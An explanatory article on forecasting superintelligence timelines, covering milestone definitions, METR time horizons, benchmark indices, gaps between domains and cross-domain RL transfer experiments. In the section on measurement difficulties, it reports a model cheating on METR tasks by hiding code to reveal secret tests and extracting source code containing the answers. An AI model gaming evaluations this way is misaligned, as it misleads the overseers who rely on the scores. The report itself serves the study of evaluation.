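# Superintelligence timelines and the speed at which AI capabilities move from one domain to another

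## What a superintelligence timeline forecasts

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. People who follow AI also use "timeline" more loosely, for the wait until any of several milestones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists some of these in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the development of a system with some stated capability, an effect on the physical world, the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. Two forecasters who both say "2030" may therefore be predicting very different events. A timeline that others can check specifies its milestone, gives probabilities for the possible dates, and includes the conditions under which it holds.

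### Medians and most likely years

Forecasters usually summarize the distribution by its median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. A hypothetical forecast shows how much information the median omits.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 16% | 28% |
| 2029 | 13% | 41% |
| 2030 | 10% | 51% |
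| 2031–2034 | 19% | 70% |
| 2035–2039 | 10% | 80% |
| 2040–2049 | 10% | 90% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030. The same forecast gives a 12% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 20% chance of arrival in 2040 or later. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2028, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is only 28%. The distribution is lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than now but has no latest possible date, and this makes the median later than the mode.

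In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reproduces the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, held in March 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probability peaked in 2028, with 27% of the total falling by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval (from the 10th to the 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord objects that a listener who hears "four years" takes it to mean three to five, which is a narrower range than Kokotajlo meant.

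Newspapers have confused the most likely date in a forecast with the median. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. That year was the most likely date, but Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was already 2028. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old most likely date with the new model's median-based date and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects them. The group's forecasts had moved later, but part of the reported gap came from comparing two different statistics.

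Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that small errors in an exponential growth rate compound into enormous differences in date, so the mean or median may be a poor guide to decisions. This is a good reason to ask every forecaster for the 10th and 90th percentiles, but a weaker reason to drop the median, which is still the easiest way to compare a forecaster's view with their view six months earlier.

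Forecasts can also depend on conditions, which readers often miss. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to be capable of replacing human AI researchers in 2027, but only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. Suppose that the invented forecast above also assumes no slowdown. Its author puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%, and thinks that one would cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 from 51% to 15%. The unconditional probability is then 0.75 × 51% + 0.25 × 15%, or 42%, and the median moves to somewhere between 2031 and 2034, even though the author's opinion of the technology has not changed.

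### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known milestone, but it has no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many definitions. One of them, from OpenAI, is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. Genewein and colleagues define it as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives one reason to favour this approach: the median forecast of AI academics in a 2023 survey was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

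Much of the confusion goes away when the number of domains a milestone covers is separated from how good the AI must be in each. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a well-known grading scheme by Morris and colleagues that rates the two separately. A system's performance can be "Competent" (at the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (90th), "Virtuoso" (99th) or "Superhuman", and its range can be narrow or general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a narrow system that performed at the Virtuoso level but could only play Go.

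The milestones that matter for superintelligence forecasts run as follows, from the fewest domains to the most.

| Milestone | Domains it requires | Level it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Software engineering | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research, meaning coding plus research taste | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
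| AGI | Most cognitive domains | Roughly the median human |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive domains | Better than top human experts |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive domains | Much better than the best humans |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. The table is ordered by breadth, which need not be the order of arrival. AGI requires ability in many more domains than SAR, but far less ability in each, so it could arrive first.

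AI Futures Project sets a test for each of its milestones. An AC, running on 5% of an AI company's computing power, would code as productively on its own as the company's whole human coding staff would without AI. A SAR must also pass that test and, using a further 1% of the computing power, show as much research taste as the company would have if all its researchers were as good as the best one. A TED-AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. Across the same 95% of jobs, an ASI would exceed the best human by twice the margin between the best human and the median professional.

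Genewein and colleagues set the bar for ASI higher still. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it does so perhaps ten times faster. Mowshowitz, by contrast, is willing to call even a SAR a form of superintelligence. A date forecast under one definition does not apply to the others, so readers need to know which definition the forecaster used to interpret a headline such as "superintelligence by 2028".

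### Why the slowest domain sets the date

A domain here is a family of tasks that share skills and ways of judging success, such as coding, mathematics or robotics. AI capability is "jagged", meaning that it is far above human level in some domains and below it in others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the day it qualifies as AGI, because its weakest domains will be the last to reach the required level.

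The same logic applies to any milestone that requires every domain. Suppose there are only four domains, and AI surpasses the top experts in coding in 2027, in mathematics in 2028, in medical diagnosis in 2031 and in commercial negotiation in 2035. TED-AI then arrives in 2035. The average of the four dates is 2030, but in that year AI has yet to surpass the top experts in two of the domains. Surpassing them in coding a year earlier would not change when TED-AI arrives, but a new training method that brought negotiation forward to 2032 would bring TED-AI forward by three years, even with the coding and mathematics dates unchanged.

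When a forecast uses probabilities instead of fixed dates, the chance that all domains reach the required level can be much lower than the chance that any one of them does. If each of the four domains has an even chance of reaching that level by the end of 2030, and they are independent, the chance that all four do so is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The chance for all four reaches 50% only when the chance for each is about 84%. If the four instead advance together, so that whatever brings one to the required level brings the rest, the chance for all four is 50%. In either case, it can't exceed the chance for the least advanced domain. A forecaster therefore needs to know how closely the domains are linked as well as how fast the leading ones are advancing.

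Hendrycks and colleagues score each of their ten domains and take the arithmetic mean. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that high scores in some domains can then mask the complete absence of ability in another. For example, scores of 100, 100, 100 and 0 average to 75. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping a profile over ten cognitive faculties, which distinguishes a system above the human median in all ten from one that falls short in a single faculty. A profile is therefore more useful than an average for estimating when AI will reach a milestone that requires every domain.

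The word "virtually" in the definitions softens the rule somewhat. A test set at 95% of remote jobs allows the other 5% to lag indefinitely, so the date depends on a late domain but not the very last. The date then depends heavily on the cut-off. Ord, in a reply to a reader, worries about a similar test set at 99%, where the forecast can depend on how hard the final 1% of jobs are. People may reserve some of those jobs for a human because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which has little to do with how far AI has changed the world.

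### What forecasters can measure

Much of the data on AI progress comes from checkable tasks, whose results a person or program can judge easily and reliably. Examples include proving a theorem or writing software that must pass tests. These tasks make convenient benchmarks and suit reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

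Forecasters rely most on the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled human needs for it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, explains how it measures this. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human working time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours; the agent is typically several times faster when it succeeds. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not extend to everything a person can do in two hours. It expects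 horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude; for scale, two orders of magnitude below two hours is 72 seconds.

A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who took different tests. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that success on a hard benchmark counts for more. The AI company Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. A single score still depends on which benchmarks go into it, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows this with separate scores for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity.

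The inputs behind the scores can be combined into effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a better algorithm counts the same as more hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and warn that each factor is uncertain. Forecasters define the pace of progress as the current rate of capability gain divided by a historical rate, so at a pace of 2x, one year brings as much progress as two years did at the historical rate.

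To get a date from any of this, forecasters must decide how much effective compute a milestone needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe how the AI Futures Project first based its figure for AC on METR's time horizon. The group has since added two alternatives: the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at AI companies, and revenue. The time horizon and the speed-up both measure coding.

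### From a few domains to all of them

The evidence comes from a few domains where AI is progressing quickly, chiefly coding, mathematics and AI research. This is the central difficulty in forecasting TED-AI or ASI, because those forecasts cover all domains and the date depends on the slowest one. It is much less of a problem for forecasting AC, which is a coding milestone.

The simplest way fast progress in coding could affect other domains is direct transfer, in which training or progress in one domain causes a gain in another. A model that learns to debug large programs might also become better at planning a clinical trial. Transfer may instead be weak, with each domain advancing separately on its own data and training and sharing little except a growing supply of computation. Coding results would then provide little evidence about progress in negotiation or medicine, and a forecaster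 would have to estimate each lagging domain on its own evidence.

The remaining possibility is that AI does the research that the lagging domains need. A SAR has to master only AI research, but it could then invent training methods that bring the other domains up to standard. Mowshowitz assumes this route and expects TED-AI or ASI to follow quickly once a SAR exists. The AI Futures Project's model also relies on AI research, but the step from research skill to general skill is among its least certain parts, and the project describes its own translation from one to the other as "very rough".

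## How far apart the domains are, and how the gap is measured

How far any of these routes has to go depends on how far the slow domains trail the fast ones. Forecasters estimate that gap in two ways. They can express AI's performance in each domain as a length of human working time, which lets them compare a programming task with a drive across town. They can also collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and see how closely the scores move together. Both methods work best in the domains where AI is already strong, but the date of superintelligence depends on the others.

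### Estimating a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the main example of the human-time approach. METR times professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average and gives them the same instructions as the AI. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, with each run scored as pass or fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before the scores count.

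In the logistic curve that METR fits to these results, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the time humans need for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β is a slope that describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%, whatever the slope. On METR's original tasks β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of task length divided the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in 65% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

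An AI's success rate varies a lot among tasks of the same length, which the smooth curve doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore little help in predicting whether an AI can do a particular two-hour job.

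Any single horizon is also imprecise. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The growth rate is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the slope of the trend. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

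The choice of tasks has made a larger difference. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. Although the models had not changed, the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older ones (GPT-4's fell by a third or more) and raised those of newer ones. Over the full period since 2019, the doubling time was still 196 days.

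### The comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea outside software. It includes almost no new experiments and instead uses nine existing benchmarks, chosen because they had published scores for many leading models and some evidence of how long the tasks take people.

When a benchmark's results were split by difficulty, the researchers could estimate both the horizon and the slope. When only an overall percentage was available, they assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. They tested this shortcut on METR's own suite, where they also had the full data. The horizons from the two methods were always within a factor of two of each other and usually within 25%.

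| Domain | Benchmarks | Source of the human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research tasks | METR's own suite | Timed professionals, with some estimates | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | A researcher's own typical times | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, mock AIME | A researcher's own times; exam time limits | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months (mock AIME about 3) |
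| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Annotations by experts | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen or browser | OSWorld, WebArena | Demonstrations and recorded sessions | 40 to 100 times shorter than the rest | Similar to the rest |

The ranges for programming, mathematics and science describe those benchmarks as a group. Some of the human times behind them are very rough. For LiveCodeBench, the researcher Thomas Kwa used his own typical times from preparing for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. For MATH, he timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right.

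Time horizons for computer use, where agents work by clicking through a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the leading domains. If the leading domains had horizons of about 100 minutes, those for computer use would be between 1 and 2.5 minutes. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. Many of the failures on OSWorld were badly aimed mouse clicks, but this may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the page as text.

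Driving improved more slowly than the other domains. METR took reports of how far Tesla's driver-assistance system travelled between human interventions, converted distance to time at assumed speeds, and treated an hour without intervention as success at an hour-long task. The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months. Drivers might use the system only where they trust it, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so this trend for one company's product is a poor guide to driving as a whole.

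A time horizon is meaningful only where longer tasks are harder for the AI. The method failed for video understanding, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this small decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. The decline is probably small because a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than a question about a short one. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was an equally poor guide to difficulty and had no significant correlation with the success of OpenAI's o1 model.

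METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that within five years AI might reach horizons of days to weeks even in domains where its horizon was then only seconds to minutes. This is the study's most optimistic claim and its least supported, because computer use was the only domain with a very short horizon. METR said it could not tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. Its benchmarks also left out most of the skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

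The study is out of date. Its computer-use figures are from March 2025, and the leading software horizon has since risen from about 100 minutes to 16 hours, the most METR can measure. Later evidence on the spread between domains is patchier. In a list of the method's limitations published by METR, one of the researchers who developed it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

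In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported its agents' success rates on different kinds of work inside the company. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These percentages don't convert into horizons, because typical task length may differ between kinds of work, but they show that "AI research" is a mixture of easy and hard domains.

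### From a gap to a date

If the horizon in a lagging domain keeps doubling at a steady rate, simple arithmetic gives the time it needs to reach the level that the leading domain has today:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leading horizon ÷ lagging horizon)

A hundredfold gap is log₂(100), or 6.64 doublings. The lagging domain would need about 27 months to reach the leading domain's current level at four months per doubling, and just over 46 months at seven. METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind fits this calculation, since a fiftyfold gap is 5.64 doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each.

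| Gap | 4-month doubling | 5-month doubling | 7-month doubling | 20-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 13.3 months | 16.6 months | 23.3 months | 66.4 months |
| 50 times | 22.6 months | 28.2 months | 39.5 months | 112.9 months |
| 100 times | 26.6 months | 33.2 months | 46.5 months | 132.9 months |

The rate matters much more than the size of the gap. A forecaster who mistakes a hundredfold gap for a fiftyfold one is off by one doubling, which takes four months at the fastest rate in the table. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 6.64 doublings, so mistaking a five-month doubling time for a four-month one makes the forecast 6.64 months too short. Real disagreements about the rate are larger. At METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, all for software, closing the same hundredfold gap would take 19, 29 or 43 months. At the pace of Tesla's driving system, it would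 take 11 years.

The formula does not give the date when the lagging domain will catch up, because the leading domain keeps improving. If the horizons in both domains double every four months, the hundredfold gap never closes and the lagging domain stays 27 months behind. To catch up, it must improve faster. If its horizon doubled every three months while the leader's doubled every four, catching up would take 12 × 6.64 months, or more than six and a half years. A milestone such as TED-AI, the top-expert level, requires each domain to reach a fixed human level, whether or not the domains are equal. For such a milestone, the forecaster should replace the leading horizon in the formula with the horizon the milestone requires in that domain, which is usually unknown.

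A further assumption is that every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, to the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use had the same flat stretch, an AI with a two-minute horizon might advance very quickly at first and then slow down, so a forecast based on its early doubling time would give too early a date. But Fithian's curve comes from software tasks, and in another domain the flat stretch could lie elsewhere or not exist.

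### What benchmark scores have in common

The other method needs no human times. It starts from the observation that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and asks how much of the pattern a single number per model can explain. The ECI is such a number. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the mathematics for an index of mathematical ability built on the same principle. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

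P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that a is 1 and a model has an ability of 2. It answers a question of difficulty 1 correctly 73% of the time and a question of difficulty 3 only 27% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together come closest to the real results.

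The predictions depend only on differences between abilities, so the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them for its mathematics index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to match the ECI. A point on the index is meaningful only by comparison with something else. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success.

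The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects to this whole family of measures. It argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them, because a small rise in score may reflect a very large gain in capability or almost none. If so, a claim that progress has doubled in speed has no clear meaning. The objection is strong against raw percentages and weaker against an index that places questions of many difficulties on one scale, though the distances on such an index still depend on an assumed curve. Time horizons use a natural unit, the minute, but Fithian's result suggests that even minutes are unequal steps. The same caution applies to METR's finding, reported in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that scores on Anthropic's version of the index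 have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

The index doesn't show how a model's scores differ from what its single number predicts. Suppose that number predicts 60% on both a coding benchmark and a chart-reading benchmark, but the model gets 75% and 45%. The differences of +15 and −15 points are the model's unevenness. Separate scores for each domain, like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, preserve this information.

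Analysts usually report how much of the variation between models the common factor explains, but this share depends heavily on which models they include, so a high share does not by itself show that capability is general. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across models because the sample runs from very old models to very new ones, and each domain adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. General ability then explains 20² ÷ (20² + 5²), or 94%, of the variation in a domain's scores. If the sample is restricted to models from a single year, among which general ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the share falls to 50%, even though the domain-specific variation is the same. In either sample, a domain 5 points below a model's general level is one doubling behind by Naam's rule of thumb.

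Even a share of 94% would not show transfer between domains. If AI companies bought separate training data for coding and for law every year, and neither kind of data helped with the other subject, newer models would still be better than older ones at both. Across ten years of models, the two scores would correlate almost perfectly, but only because the companies had spent money on both subjects over the same years. If they then stopped buying legal data, models would keep improving at coding but not at law. Comparing models of the same age and size removes only some of this confusion, because a company with better engineers may make models that are better at everything. To find out whether training in one domain improves performance in another, researchers have to train a model on one and test it on the other.

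The common factor is still useful for forecasting as long as its causes last. If increases in computing power and spending have improved capabilities in all the domains together, a forecaster can reasonably expect further increases to do the same. That expectation becomes risky when companies begin to favour some domains over others.

### Whether progress has accelerated everywhere

Some evidence suggests that this has already happened. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, its own mathematics index, METR's time horizon, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process.

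Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fitted each of the three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. Epoch AI can't say which change was responsible, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months. Several other accelerating curves fitted any one measure nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress accelerated than it is a basis for extrapolating a particular rate.

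WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The data include only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. Even so, if the faster progress were general, it would be especially likely to appear in a coding benchmark. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are far from independent confirmations, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose results are harder to check.

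If the lagging domains did miss the speed-up in the leading ones, the gap has been growing. Suppose the time horizons in the leading domains went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, while the horizon in another domain kept doubling every seven. The ratio between them would then grow about 2.4-fold each year, and a tenfold gap would become hundredfold in a little over two and a half years.

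### Why the measurements are becoming harder

METR's tasks are nearly too easy to measure the leading models. By early 2026 its suite had 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR says that systematic errors in those estimates may have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025, and it now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

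Cheating has made the gap harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs, so it is a poor basis for comparing models, let alone domains.

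The tasks are also tidier than real work, and making them longer would not fix that. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists METR's own admissions that a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few punish mistakes. Witkin also criticises the small and unrepresentative group of human testers and concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a poor sample of testers mostly shifts the level of the horizons, and ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that such shifts do not much change the growth rate. The tidiness of the tasks is a more serious problem, because AI may improve more slowly on messy work, in which case the growth rate would be wrong too.

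Records from inside AI companies allow a partial check of estimates derived from benchmarks. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while an expert in the exact field may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to three or four times.

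Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but whether it is depends on the success rate used to measure it. According to OpenAI, its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the two March figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes. The October figures put it at a little over two hours, which implies a doubling roughly every five months, close to the benchmark trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the data. Still, the difference in growth between the two horizons is large enough to explain how one observer can see rapid progress and another very little.

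It also supports part of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% success is a low bar and that a graph based on it cannot address reliability. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but concedes that this is not an independent measurement, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Some work is worth automating only above 98% success. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than its whole current suite.

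METR has responded with a new measure, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human labour. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this measure has no ceiling, but it works only for tasks where improvement can be quantified.

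Judgment is harder to score. METR's broader update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff reportedly judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from inside AI research, supposedly one of the leading domains. They also cannot be put into the catch-up formula, because there is no obvious way to count the doublings between a useless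 evaluation and a useful one.

The hardest bias to correct comes from how developers choose what to test. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two. Benchmarks built this way will nearly always show fast progress soon after they appear. Domains where AI is far from competent attract few benchmarks, so their slow trends are missing from the comparison. The measured gaps between domains are therefore probably too small, and the measured growth rates in the lagging domains probably too high, by amounts nobody has been able to estimate.

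## Whether training in one domain improves the others

Showing transfer requires an experiment, because benchmark scores can rise together without it. Since 2025, several research groups have trained small open models on one domain and measured how their performance changed in others.

### Where transfer can arise

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a large mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. Proofs, contracts and bug reports share much of their vocabulary and many patterns of inference. The model uses one set of parameters for all of them, so what it learns from one kind of text can help with another. This transfer is hard to isolate because the model is trained on every subject in the same run.

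Transfer can also arise later, when developers train the pretrained model on a much narrower set of tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions. In RL, it writes its own attempts and learns from their scores. Almost all the RL experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem. The training signal for an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so RL can only build on tasks where the model already succeeds occasionally.

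The experiments all start from a pretrained model, so they measure transfer during the training that follows. They do not test the effect of pretraining itself, though it may explain the results.

### How a transfer experiment works

Researchers train a model on domain A and test it on domain B. They compare its score with the untrained model's to see whether training on A helped, and with the score of a model trained on B to see how much of the gain from training directly on B it achieved.

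In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time, then tested it on the other three. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The puzzle domain mixed 36 other types of task.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
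|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | about 40% | about 10% | about 21% | about 2% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, which is 94% of the 25.7-point gain from training on mathematics itself. Training on mathematics raised the logic score by 9.0 points, only 12% of the 76.6-point gain from training on logic. A forecaster therefore can't describe the link between two domains with a single number. The transfer that matters for superintelligence is from the leading domains to the lagging ones, and that was the weak direction in this experiment.

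### Which domains gain

A larger experiment found a similar split. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about data tables unless trained on those domains directly. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores much more on easier tests than on hard ones such as the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

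Both groups suggest the same explanation. Pretraining data contain a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost any subject draws out abilities the model already has. Logic puzzles are rarer in pretraining data, so the model has to learn to solve them during RL. This is still a hypothesis. A direct test would pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of logic text and then give them the same RL.

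*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked at domains closer to professional work, including law, finance and medicine. It compared 18 open models with their versions before RL. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the domains the RL had covered and fell by 3.19 points in other domains. Results varied widely between models. Scores outside the trained domains fell for 12 of the 18 models, and scores within them fell for eight.

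The 18 models also differed in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. None improved significantly on the combined tests outside its own domain. Mathematics training improved coding but worsened performance on the knowledge-heavy tests. In a separate run, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics did better, gaining 1.41 points outside mathematics and 6.47 within it.

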